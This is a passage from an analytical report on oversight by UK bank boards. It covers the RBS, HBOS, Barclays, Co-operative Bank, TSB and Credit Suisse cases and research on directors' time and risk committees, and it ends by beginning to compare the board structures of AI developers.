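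Approvals have also become faster. The PRA's median time for deciding a case fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. The FCA reported that the PRA decided 98 per cent of applications within two months, and the government wants to cut the legal limit from three months to two. Faster decisions help banks fill vacancies, but give the regulators less time to examine a candidate's other commitments.

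The second set of changes was still a proposal in December. On 22 October, the FCA and PRA opened consultations on ending certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Certification is a yearly check by firms on staff below the senior managers, so ending it would have little direct effect on boards. The FCA estimates that the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year. The LMA, an insurance trade body, wanted the changes sooner (Recamara, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, 2026).

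The plan to approve fewer senior managers in advance could matter more to boards. The number of roles facing enhanced checks would fall significantly, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). For some roles, the FCA would let firms notify it of an appointment instead of seeking approval, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people could get through. If the final list of notified roles included the chair of a bank or of its risk committee, the regulators would lose the chance to question an overcommitted candidate before the appointment, as they have already lost it for ordinary non-executives.

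## What later inquiries found about UK bank boards

In 2009 MPs blamed non-executives for giving their banks too little time. Regulators who later examined the records of RBS and HBOS, two of the largest failures of 2008, put less weight on time than on weak challenge to executives, poor information and, at HBOS, directors' limited knowledge of banking. Similar faults appeared at banks that got into trouble after Walker's review, including a Swiss bank with a full-time chair.

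### RBS: 19 meetings about one takeover

The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) found "substantive failures of Board effectiveness" at RBS, even though its 17 directors had had successful careers, the chair let everyone speak, and the formal procedures met the standards of the time. The audit committee handled risk. The failures were clearest in the 2007 purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, for which RBS and two partners paid €71.1 billion, then a record for a bank takeover. RBS's share was about €27 billion, or roughly 61 per cent of its main regulatory capital.

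The directors gave the deal regular attention. The board discussed it seven times between 28 March and 26 September, and a committee open to every director discussed it another 12 times, which works out to a meeting about every ten days. In its chapter on governance, the FSA counted meetings rather than the days directors spent. If the average meeting took half a day, a director who attended them all would have spent nine and a half days on the takeover, before any reading, compared with the 25 days Walker thought typical for a whole year.

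At the first meeting, the executives told the board that the bid was not a "must do" deal and would be hard to carry out. On 26 April RBS sent ABN AMRO a detailed request for information. Three days later RBS received two lever arch folders and a CD. On 3 May the executives reported to the board that nothing they had found undermined the commercial case, although ABN AMRO's controls were weaker than RBS's own. After several hours of discussion, the directors decided to bid.

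The directors had so few days because ABN AMRO was selling its American business, LaSalle, to another bank, and rival offers had to arrive by 6 May. Directors with no other commitments would have faced the same deadline and had the same two folders of information. The board could have refused to bid on so little information, but every decision to go ahead was unanimous. One former director later spoke of "group-think" and could not remember any colleague saying they were worried.

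Past success made the ABN AMRO bid look safer. RBS had also bought NatWest in 2000 without inside information, and most of the surprises had been pleasant. Its directors were also reassured that regulators supervised ABN AMRO and that Barclays wanted to buy it too. The investment bankers advising RBS earned most of their fee only if the deal succeeded, so the FSA found it hard to regard them as independent. Recommendation 26 addressed this conflict. The FSA went further than Walker and proposed that regulators consider whether boards should take advice on major acquisitions from someone with no success fee.

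Better advice might not have stopped the deal. RBS's finance director said his colleagues had not seen the details of ABN AMRO's structured credit, the complex securities built from loans that later lost much of their value. But RBS held similar assets and was not worried about them. The FSA accepted that the board might have gone ahead even after a full investigation.

The best evidence of a shortage of time at RBS comes from the board's reviews of its own performance. In 2005 a quarter of the directors were dissatisfied with how the board examined strategy, and directors wanted more time to debate it. A year later, about a third seemed unhappy with the board's role in setting strategy. In July 2008 the head of internal audit told the chair that directors felt strongly about their limited influence. They complained of "good news" reporting and of decisions the executives had in effect already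 made.

These directors wanted more time on the agenda, which is different from a letter of appointment that requires more days. A chair can provide that time by dropping routine items or adding a strategy day, but a longer discussion achieves little if the executives have already settled the matter. When asked which proposals the board had substantially changed, the non-executives gave few examples, mainly the size of an investment in Bank of China and some reduced bonuses.

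The reports that reached the board in early 2007 also omitted RBS's growing holdings of "super senior" securities, the supposedly safest slices of bundles of mortgage debt. The investment banking division did not produce enough information to track them until April. The FSA lawyers who considered enforcement doubted that earlier reports would have changed much, because most of the market also thought these securities were very safe. A director who spent more days on the role might have found the holdings sooner and still not recognised the danger.

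The FSA had its own reasons to be careful about blame, since it had supervised RBS and admitted that its supervision was inadequate. UK Parliament's *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published* (2011) records that Walker was also a specialist adviser to the Treasury Committee on the inquiry. The FSA's support for separate risk committees and better challenge is therefore not wholly independent confirmation of his views. The dates, the number of meetings and the directors' complaints are stronger evidence because they come from RBS's records.

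### HBOS: two or three hours a month

HBOS lost its money mostly on ordinary lending, especially to property companies. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated that losses in three of its divisions would have made it insolvent however it had funded itself, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013). The Commission called the board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose", as quoted in *UK* (2013), from the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the regulators FCA and PRA, gives more detail about what directors did.

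The board met monthly, usually for two to three hours, with between nine and 16 items on the agenda. That allowed between seven and a half and 20 minutes an item. Over a year, the scheduled meetings took 24 to 36 hours, or about three to four and a half working days. A director could have increased their time commitment from 25 days to 33 without the board meeting for any longer.

Board papers could run to many hundreds of pages and arrived about five days before each meeting. The directors who spoke to the FCA and PRA said they had enough time to read them. They had a reason to say so, since otherwise they would have been admitting that they approved a failed bank's strategy without reading the papers. Still, nobody seems to have blamed the bank's failure on a lack of reading time.

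Short meetings also mattered less than they might have, because directors largely argued over proposals beforehand. If they could not agree on one, it came off the agenda. This saved time in the boardroom, but a director with doubts might never learn that colleagues shared them.

Lord Stevenson, the chair of HBOS, seems to have been close to the business. He told the FSA in 2007 that he was "part-time (but not non-executive)", and a colleague described him as very involved. HBOS paid him a base fee of £708,000 that year, and he could also receive a performance-related share award worth up to the same amount. Chairs of most other UK banks had no such incentive. The FCA and PRA thought the incentive might have brought him too close to the executives, and judged that he had at times lost his objectivity. In March 2008, seven months before HBOS failed, he assured the chair of the FSA that the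 bank was in as safe a harbour as possible.

This supports Walker's preference for a flat fee. It also gives some support to the underwriters' worry about chairs who act like executives, though the FCA and PRA do not say how many days Stevenson worked. His case suggests that closeness to the business can make a chair more confident in it rather than more critical.

HBOS's directors received warnings, but had to find them among more positive information. The bank's investor relations team, whose job was to present HBOS to shareholders, coordinated the monthly book of performance figures. Between 2006 and 2008 Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending, repeatedly told the board that his loans were good and his strategy was low-risk. During the same period the board regularly received a growing list of very large loans to companies with weak credit ratings. The FCA and PRA found no evidence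 that anyone challenged him about the contradiction.

Directors can check a short list of large loans against an executive's description of them in a few days, but only if they know what a worrying loan looks like, and few of HBOS's non-executives did. Of the eleven who served alongside Stevenson between 2005 and 2008, only John Mack had run any part of a bank. Stevenson had cited Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America, to MPs as evidence of the board's expertise. Mack joined in May 2007, after HBOS had made many of its worst loans.

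The non-executives spent time with the bank's individual businesses. Each division had a risk control committee that included at least two of them and met at least four times a year, an arrangement that consultants had praised in 2004. But the chair of the corporate division's committee, Sir Ron Garrick, an industrialist, said his earlier knowledge of banking came only from companies' borrowing and overdrafts. Sir Charles Dunstone, who chaired the retail committee, agreed that he would have relied on others for an informed view of the bank's risk controls. He was also chief executive of Carphone Warehouse at the time, the kind of busy director MPs had complained about, but the FCA and PRA criticised his knowledge rather than his other commitments.

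An outsider needs time to learn the business. The FCA and PRA thought that an intensive induction and regular training could have made the non-executives better at challenging the executives on technical matters. HBOS offered meetings with managers and occasional training, and left directors to arrange much of the rest themselves. The regulators' view is the strongest support in either inquiry for Walker's extra days. Garrick's committee might have benefited from spending eight more days a year learning how a corporate loan goes bad, but probably would have gained little from spending them on more papers from Cummings.

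HBOS also had no board risk committee and no steady source of internal advice. It created the post of group risk director in 2005 and filled it three times by 2008, twice with people who had no experience of risk work. None stayed longer than 18 months. An executive committee meant to look at risk across the group met only once, in January 2005. A board risk committee would have had a good chance of noticing this. It would have been less likely to get useful figures, because in April 2008 more than a fifth of the corporate division's credit ratings were out of date.

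### Three cases that surfaced after Walker

The boards of Barclays, the Co-operative Bank and TSB all came under investigation after Walker published his recommendations. Some of the conduct predated them, and only Barclays belonged to the FTSE 100 group they were meant for.

| | Barclays | Co-operative Bank | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Staff manipulated the bank's LIBOR submissions | The bank was £1.5 billion short of capital | Customers lost access to accounts after a computer migration |
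| When it happened | 2005–2009 | A merger in 2009, then further mistakes until 2013 | 2015–2018 |
| When it became public | June 2012 | June 2013 | April 2018 |
| In the FTSE 100 | Yes | No, part of the Co-operative Group | No, a subsidiary of the Spanish bank Sabadell |
| Main explanation | Culture and pay | A bad merger, weak control of risk and capital, and an inexperienced board | An over-ambitious plan that the board did not challenge enough |

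LIBOR was an average of the interest rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another. To make their own trades more profitable, some Barclays traders asked colleagues to adjust the bank's estimates. During the crisis, Barclays also submitted low figures so that it would not look short of money. Regulators in London and Washington fined it £290 million in June 2012, and the chair, Marcus Agius, and the chief executive, Bob Diamond, resigned within a week.

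The Libor manipulation at Barclays had ended by the time Walker finished his review, so it is not evidence that his recommendations failed. When the FSA fined the bank, it found that compliance staff had heard concerns about the submissions three times in 2007 and 2008 and had not dealt with them effectively. Barclays had a board risk committee throughout, but the concerns did not reach it. A non-executive working 36 days a year would have learned of them only by talking to staff several levels down who knew about them.

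The board's conduct between 2010 and 2012 is a fairer test. Barclays' annual reports put the chair's minimum commitment at 60 per cent of a full-time role, a little under Walker's two-thirds. From 2010 Agius also chaired the British Bankers' Association, the trade body that ran LIBOR. In early 2012 the FSA warned the board about the tone its senior managers set, and in April Lord Turner wrote to Agius about a pattern of aggressive dealings with regulators. The directors had a clear outside opinion on the bank's culture some months before the fines, but they did not change the leadership until the scandal broke.

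Barclays then asked Anthony Salz, a lawyer and banker, to review its business practices. In April 2013 he traced its problems mainly to culture. He found that Barclays had grown quickly without a shared set of values, its pay rewarded revenue, and too many staff asked only whether something was legal. He wanted the board to lead the change. But Barclays paid for the review, and culture is harder to date and measure than a loan loss.

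The Co-operative Bank's most expensive mistake was its merger with Britannia, a building society, in August 2009, three months before Walker's final report. Britannia had a large portfolio of commercial property loans that later went bad. Sir Christopher Kelly, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the events for the bank and its parent, concluded in April 2014 that the bank had not examined those loans properly before the merger. RBS had made a similar error on a larger scale, and Recommendation 26 came too late for both banks.

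The bank made its later mistakes under the new expectations. It spent heavily on a computer system that it then abandoned, managed its capital badly, and tried to buy 632 branches from Lloyds when it was unable to absorb them. The PRA later found serious flaws in how the bank managed risk. Kelly thought its board lacked the experience to oversee a bank that had become much larger and more complicated.

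The chair from 2010 was Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former councillor who had worked briefly in a bank when young. In November 2013 he told MPs that the bank had assets of about £3 billion, when it had about £47 billion. Spending more time in the role might have taught him the correct figure, but the bank had appointed someone with far more to learn than most chairs.

Flowers's appointment also exposes a weakness in Walker's advice to favour proven leadership over financial experience where a board could not find both. Walker meant someone who had successfully led a major board, which Flowers had not. The FSA approved him after an interview. One of its officials later told MPs that it had relied partly on two deputy chairs with financial experience, although Walker had warned about this kind of reliance on a few experts.

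TSB is the clearest case of a board deciding under post-crisis rules. It had been part of Lloyds and still rented Lloyds's computer systems, so its new owner, Sabadell, built it a replacement. TSB planned to move its five million customers in November 2017, postponed the move, and went ahead over a weekend in April 2018. Up to 1.9 million people were locked out of their accounts at some point, and some customers saw other people's accounts. The bank did not return to normal until December.

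TSB's board asked the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm reported in November 2019 that the directors should have questioned the revised timetable more closely. Some parts of the project were as much as seven months late, yet the new plan added only about four months. A director could notice that mismatch in much less than a day, without knowing how to build a computer system. The firm also criticised moving almost everything at once and the lack of evidence that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, was ready to run the new system.

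The chair, Richard Meddings, had been in the post for only two months at the time of the migration, although he had joined the board the previous year and had long experience as a bank finance director. TSB called in IBM within days of the failure, and IBM's engineers reported that they had seen no evidence of rigorous tests for deciding whether the system was ready. IBM's role was very close to the one Walker had imagined for an outside adviser, but its advice would have been far more useful before the migration. The FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022.

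A risk committee asks for advice when something worries it. At TSB, the executives and their supplier kept reporting that the system would be ready, so the directors saw little need for a second opinion. A rule requiring an independent check before any migration of that size would have applied whether or not they were worried. Walker's July draft, which called for outside input in the normal course, was closer to such a rule than his final version.

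### Credit Suisse: a full-time chair

Switzerland offers a test of the stronger recommendation that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards made in 2013. Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, described its chair in annual reports as a full-time non-executive, as the Swiss regulator, FINMA, expected. The bank also had a board risk committee. In March 2023 it was close to collapse, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS, with state guarantees and emergency central bank loans.

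Credit Suisse's directors had plenty of warnings. In 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few shares, failed to pay. A law firm that investigated for the board found that Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits, and that staff who knew this had not acted firmly. In the month Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse also had to freeze $10 billion of funds linked to the finance company Greensill. The head of the board's risk committee gave up his seat soon afterwards.

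FINMA reviewed the collapse in December 2023. It had carried out 108 inspections at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, including 113 it considered high or critical risks. FINMA blamed poor execution of the bank's strategy, repeated scandals and weak risk management. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry held the bank's directors and executives responsible for years of mismanagement and criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements.

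A full-time chair was not enough to save Credit Suisse, though it may have helped in ways nobody can see. The post also changed hands twice in nine months. Urs Rohner left in April 2021 after ten years, and his successor, António Horta-Osório, resigned in January 2022 after breaking quarantine rules. Even a full-time chair needs months to learn a bank of that size. But Rohner had a decade of full-time work in which to change the bank's attitude to risk, so the British Commission was too optimistic if it expected a chair's hours to achieve much alone.

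### Why large UK banks have done better since

The record since 2009 is much more favourable for the banks Walker had in mind. No large UK bank needed a rescue when the pandemic closed much of the economy in the spring of 2020, or when several American banks failed and depositors abandoned Credit Suisse in March 2023. The only UK bank to fail in 2023 was Silicon Valley Bank's small UK subsidiary, which HSBC bought for £1.

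More attentive boards may have contributed to this, but other reforms over the same years would have made banks safer whoever sat on their boards. The most important reform required banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The FSA estimated that, under the stricter definition adopted after the crisis, RBS had top-quality capital worth about 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. The new standard for a bank like RBS was at least 9.5 per cent, which would have prevented it from launching its bid for ABN AMRO.

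No governance reform can offer the same assurance. RBS's directors discussed the bid 19 times and agreed to it every time, and an independent adviser might not have changed their minds. A capital requirement would have stopped them even if they were all wrong. Turner, who chaired the FSA when it made this estimate, already preferred such rules to governance reform, but the arithmetic does not depend on his opinion.

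Other reforms dealt with different weaknesses:

- **Liquidity:** banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS all ran out of funding.
- **Ring-fencing:** since 2019 the largest banks have had to keep everyday UK deposits in a separate subsidiary from most investment banking. This would have done little for HBOS, which lost its money on ordinary loans.
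- **Supervision:** besides replacing the FSA, HM Treasury gave a committee at the Bank of England the job of watching for risks to the whole financial system. The Bank also began testing every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession.

The pandemic was also an unusual test because the state protected the banks' customers. It paid the wages of millions of employees who could not work, and guaranteed most or all of each emergency loan to a small business. Many borrowers who might have defaulted kept up their repayments. The largest UK banks also entered the pandemic with about three times as much top-quality capital, relative to their risks, as before the financial crisis, so they would have had a large buffer against losses even without that help.

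Large euro-area banks came through the same two episodes without a rescue. Walker's recommendations never applied to them, although their directors were also declaring more days. They were subject to similar international standards on capital and liquidity as British banks, so those standards are a more likely explanation than anything peculiar to British boards.

Capital is also only part of the explanation. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until the weekend of its sale, but customers had withdrawn well over 100 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022 because years of scandals had destroyed their trust in the bank. A better board might have prevented those scandals. A well-run board may therefore protect a bank in a way that capital cannot, though this supports good judgement and firm action more than requiring directors to serve a set number of days.

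The large UK banks all faced tougher capital rules and higher expectations of their directors at about the same time, so the fact that they all survived does not show what effect each change had. A better test would compare many banks under the same rules whose directors differed in how busy they were, or whose risk committees differed in how often they met.

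## Statistical studies of directors' time and risk committees at banks

Statistical studies, mostly of American banks, give Walker's recommendations mixed support. Banks with powerful risk departments did better in the crisis. But directors with several other posts don't clearly make a bank riskier, and American banks that set up a risk committee because the law required it became no safer. Hardly any researchers have known how many days directors worked, so nobody seems to have tested Walker's 30 to 36 days directly.

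### What researchers count instead of days

Banks don't publish their directors' hours, so researchers use whatever they can find in annual reports or regulators' files.

| Substitute for time worked | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Other board posts | How many companies compete for the director's time | One post may take 10 days a year and another 150 |
| Attendance | Whether the director came to meetings | It leaves out reading, preparation and visits |
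| Number of meetings | How often the board or committee met | Boards meet more often when the bank is in trouble |
| Declared days | How much time the director expected to give | Candidates can guess which answer the regulator wants |

The number of meetings is especially hard to interpret. Many bank boards met more than usual in the autumn of 2008 because their banks were in danger. A simple comparison for that year could show that banks with more meetings lost more money, even if every extra meeting helped.

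A poor substitute measure can also hide a real effect. If extra days make directors better at spotting risks, but the number of outside posts is only a rough guide to the days they have left for the bank, a researcher who counts posts may find a weak effect or none.

### Busy directors

Walker's advice implies that directors with fewer outside commitments oversee a bank better. In *Bank holding company performance, risk, and "busy" board of directors*, Elyasiani and Zhang (2015) found instead that US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with busier directors performed better, had steadier share prices and fewer bad loans, and seemed less likely to default. Busy directors were no more likely than others to attend fewer than 75 per cent of meetings. Those who also sat on a non-financial company's board attended more of the bank's meetings than of the other company's.

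During the 2007–2009 crisis, the period in which Walker was most concerned about risk, the link between busy directors and good performance grew stronger, but the link with lower risk grew weaker.

Zhang's *Essays on Corporate Governance of Financial and Non-Financial Firms* (2013) includes an earlier version of the study, covering 2001 to 2010, which counted directors as busy if they held at least three directorships. Like Europe's limit on directorships, this measure ignores how much time each post takes. The United Utilities chief executive whom MPs criticised had only two directorships, so would not have counted as busy. The attendance test is lenient too, since a director who misses two of eight meetings still passes.

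A more serious problem is that companies compete for good directors. Someone who has run a bank well may get four board offers, while a less able colleague gets one. The bank with the busy director may then do better because that director is more able, even though it would have done better still with more of the director's time.

Elyasiani and Zhang used instrumental variables to try to deal with this. An instrument is something that affects how busy the directors are but has no other connection with the bank's risk or profits. If banks whose directors are busy for that unrelated reason still do better, the directors' ability is a less likely explanation. Such an instrument is hard to find, because most things that make directors attractive to other companies could also affect how well they oversee the bank.

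Cooper and Uzun (2012), in *Directors with a full plate*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared banks on two measures of risk, adjusted for other differences between the banks, and found more risk where directors held more board seats, as Walker would have expected. But they could adjust only for differences they had measured. A bank with a complicated trading business may attract prominent directors and also take more risk, without either causing the other. Elyasiani and Zhang tried harder to separate cause from coincidence, so their result deserves somewhat more weight, but neither pair observed how much time directors spent on the bank.

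Gender quotas in Europe offer a cleaner test because they gave some directors more work for reasons that had little to do with their banks. When companies had to appoint more women, many chose women who already sat on boards. Burzynska and Contreras, in *The Unintended Effect of Gender Quotas on Bank Performance*, studied 414 European financial institutions between 2009 and 2016. They found that female directors took on more outside posts after the quotas, but found no evidence that this led them to neglect their existing duties. But the quotas also changed who sat on the boards, which could have hidden some harm, and the women who accepted another post may have been those with time to spare.

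An average across many banks could also hide a problem at the largest ones, where directors have the most to read. In *Board to Death*, the American law professor Jeremy Kress reports that many directors of the largest US financial institutions hold full-time executive jobs, and that most sit on at least one other company's board. These institutions are the closest American equivalents of the banks Walker had in mind. The article shows that their directors could be overloaded, but it argues for reform and does not test whether busy directors caused losses.

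Adams and Mehran (2008) examined 34 years of data on US banking companies and found that adding directors who also sat on a subsidiary's board may have increased a bank's value as its structure became more complex. Such directors spend more days on board work, but they learn about the same business in both posts. This partly supports the European rule that counts all posts within a group as one.

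### Powerful risk departments

The evidence is more favourable to Walker's proposals for the chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected details of the risk departments at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies and combined them into an index. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives, or its board risk committee met more often than average.

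Banks with a high score before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk measures how far a bank's shares fall on its worst days. In a later version covering 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that a high score in one year was followed by lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets.

Measuring the score first makes reverse causation less likely but does not rule out a common cause. Cautious executives might pay a chief risk officer well and also avoid risky mortgages, and would have avoided them whoever held the job. The index also combines the officer's status with the committee's activity, so a bank can't learn from the overall result whether to hold more committee meetings or give its chief risk officer more authority.

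Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 US banks. Those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, had better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008. Having a board risk committee made no clear difference to share returns. Walker wanted the chief risk officer to report to both the board's risk committee and an executive, which falls between the two arrangements they compared.

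The result supports letting the chief risk officer report to the board without going through the chief executive. But banks that already took risk seriously may have been more likely to set up this reporting line. The crisis was also a single event in which the same fall in house prices hit most of the banks, so the 372 banks provide much less information than 372 independent cases would. Share returns also measure only shareholders' losses and leave out those of taxpayers.

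### When the law required a risk committee

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, America's main legislative response to the crisis, made a better test possible because it forced some banks to make changes they had not chosen. It required every listed bank with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee by July 2015, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well.

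Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three co-authors used data from 2005 to 2018 to see what happened next, and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). They made two comparisons:

- They compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or chief risk officer with the change at large banks that already had one.
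- They compared banks that had to add a committee with banks just too small for the rule, using only those with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion.

Across 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk, the new requirement was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 per cent, significantly higher risk in 14 per cent, and no significant effect in the other 83 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 2.5 per cent of results would show a reduction by chance even if the requirement did nothing, so the 3 per cent is little evidence that it worked.

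This is the strongest evidence against expecting much from a compulsory committee, but it has limits. Dodd-Frank changed other rules for large banks at the same time, and too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold for the second comparison to work for chief risk officers. The years after 2013 were also fairly calm, and a committee that prevents one disaster in 20 years might have little measurable effect over five such years.

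A risk committee may also be useful without reducing risk. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank whose managers estimate that it could lose $100 million in a bad day's trading. Without a risk committee, the board might suspect that the true figure is anywhere from $75 million to $125 million. If a committee checks the calculation and narrows the range to $90–110 million, the board may feel safe letting the traders take more risk. That could benefit shareholders, but it would not reassure taxpayers.

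### Committees that banks chose for themselves

In that early version, Stulz and his co-authors found no evidence that banks with a risk committee took less risk. In the published version, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) separated banks that had set up a committee voluntarily from those that did so only when the law required it. They again found no reduction in risk at the second group, but reported lower risk at the first, especially where committee members had more expertise in risk.

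Banks that set up a committee before 2010 had lower tail risk afterwards, but their share prices fluctuated more and their returns were lower. The clearest benefit came with expertise. A committee on which half the members were experts went with bad loans about 0.25 percentage points lower, as a share of the bank's assets, than one with no experts, a large difference given that the average in 2006 was only 0.5 per cent. But the definition of an expert was generous, since it included anyone with an MBA, and a bank that recruits experts to a committee it didn't have to create probably cares about risk already.

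The study also provides direct evidence of selection, in that the banks with the most need for a risk committee were more likely to create one. In 2006 the listed American banks with a committee tended to be larger and more complex than those without, and to have less capital relative to their risks. If these banks lost as much as simpler banks in a crisis, their committees might have had no effect or might have prevented much larger losses. Of the 61 banks with over $10 billion of assets, 24 had a committee in 2006. They did no better in 2007 and 2008 than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for size, complexity and capital.

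Because of selection, the American results are also weak evidence that voluntary committees work better than compulsory ones, and so weak support for Walker's preference for comply or explain over statute. The banks that set up committees voluntarily might have stayed safer under a legal requirement too, and reluctant banks might have ignored a voluntary code.

In 2017, one of the researchers interviewed 14 chairs of bank risk committees about how their committees used their time. On average, the chairs said that regulatory matters took 54 per cent of meeting time. At that rate, a committee that meets for 20 hours a year would have about nine hours left for everything else. Walker had warned that tougher supervision would use up some of the extra days he recommended, and these interviews suggest that the amount could be large.

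The researchers concluded that the committees actively monitored risk rather than simply approving management's decisions. The chairs spoke to the chief risk officer between meetings without the chief executive, which fits that view. But when the researchers asked how often the committee disagreed with management on risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the 19 interviewees, including five from other financial firms, gave an average answer of 1.7. This may mean that the committees settled problems early, or that they seldom challenged management. The interviewees were also describing their own work.

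### Expertise as a rival explanation

The regulators' findings on HBOS suggested that a director's knowledge may matter more than the number of days they give, but the statistical evidence on financial expertise is contradictory. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it.

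The experts may have understood the risks and supported them because shareholders stood to gain, a possibility Walker had conceded. Or banks with complicated businesses may have recruited more experts because they needed them. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that experts make a board cautious.

German evidence points the other way. In 2009 the economists Harald Hau and Marcel Thum examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks, and found larger crisis losses where boards had less financial experience. But the boards with the least experience were mostly at state-owned banks, which may have lost more for other reasons, such as a weak business model. After the collapse of Credit Suisse, where the head of the drug company Roche had been a vice-chair, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) called for supervisors to measure and report the competence of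 every bank's board, in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*

The American and German results may both be right. Some German boards had very little financial experience, and a board that can't follow the discussion is unlikely to stop a bad investment. Once a board has enough people who understand banking, adding more may mainly make the board more confident.

Expertise also complicates the research on busy directors. If experts receive more invitations to join boards, the number of seats a director holds partly measures expertise. The harm from having too little time and the benefit of knowing more could then cancel out, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that time didn't matter.

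### British banks before and after 2009

Research on British banks compares the structure of boards rather than directors' time. *Independence in bank governance structure* (Harkin, Mare and Crook, 2019) covers 115 UK banks from 2003 to 2012, nearly the whole industry. Banks with a higher proportion of non-executives were less likely to fail. Banks where different people served as chair and chief executive had more bad loans but did not earn higher profits.

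The researchers suggest that a separate chair may blur responsibility, because the chief executive assumes the chair is watching the risks. This resembles the underwriters' objection to Walker's two-thirds chair. But only 9 per cent of their observations involved a combined role, usually lasting a year or two, and some of those banks may have combined the jobs for unusual reasons. The researchers also had no data on chairs' hours, so they couldn't tell whether a chair working two-thirds of full time causes more confusion than one working half.

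Akbar, Kharabsheh and colleagues (2017), in *Board Structure and Corporate Risk Taking in the UK Financial Sector*, found similar patterns over the same ten years at listed financial firms, including insurers and property companies as well as banks. The average share of non-executives on these boards rose from 57 per cent in 2003 to 82 per cent in 2008, and then only to 87 per cent by 2012, so most of the change came before Walker's review. One of their main measures of risk used up to five years of share prices, so a firm's figure for 2011 could still include the crash of 2008. This makes the measure a poor guide to what changed after the review.

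Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey's *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change* covers large banks in many countries from 2004 to 2014, including the years after the crisis. After 2009, banks that made their boards more independent became more prudent, partly by raising more capital. The researchers suggest that independent directors may have started to take account of creditors and taxpayers. But regulators were demanding more capital in the same years, and independent directors may have been quicker to accept those demands.

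### What a decisive study would need

In the most convincing study, a regulator would choose half of a group of banks at random and, for five years, require their non-executives to give 36 days a year while those at the other banks stayed at 25. Sought-after directors and risky banks would then be spread roughly evenly across both groups, so a later difference in risk would probably come from the extra time.

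The regulator would need records of the days each director spent on meetings, reading, training and visits, before and after the change. It would also need to know each director's other jobs and banking experience. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether the banks had complied, or whether directors had spent the extra days reading longer papers.

Bank failures are too rare to be the main measure of success. Even if the extra days halved the failure rate over the period from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the regulator would need about 430 banks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Harkin and his colleagues found only 115 banks in the whole of the UK, and Walker's figures were for only the few largest.

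A smaller trial would have to measure more frequent events, such as breaches of risk limits, problems found by supervisors, or proposals that the board changed or rejected. These are easier to count but less directly related to a bank's survival. A board that knew about the trial might also reject a few minor proposals to look diligent.

Because directors' workloads aren't assigned at random, researchers could look for sudden changes in them. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted directors*, studied such changes at American companies in general. When a director or chief executive died, some of the remaining directors had to take on more committee work at that company. Share prices fell at the other companies where those directors served, which suggests that investors expected them to have less time there. This is better evidence that time matters than a count of board seats,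 because the death had nothing to do with how well the other companies were run. But the study measured investors' expectations rather than the quality of oversight, and it doesn't show how many days a bank director needs.

The ECB could start by using the thousands of declarations it already holds to check whether banks whose directors declared more days went on to have fewer supervisory problems, after allowing for the banks' size and the directors' experience. Banks would also have to report the days their directors actually worked, because the declarations show only how much time directors promised.

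## How AI developers' boards oversee risk now

Walker asked who chaired a bank's board, how much time its directors gave, which committee watched its risks and whether that committee could get outside advice. Large AI developers differ widely on these points. OpenAI has a board committee that can stop the company from releasing a model. At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses most of the directors. Founders hold voting control of Alphabet (the owner of Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceX (the owner of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI). Lloyds publishes how many days a year it expects from a director, but none of these five companies is known to do so.

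### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The foundation holds only 26 per cent of the company's shares but can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker explained in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

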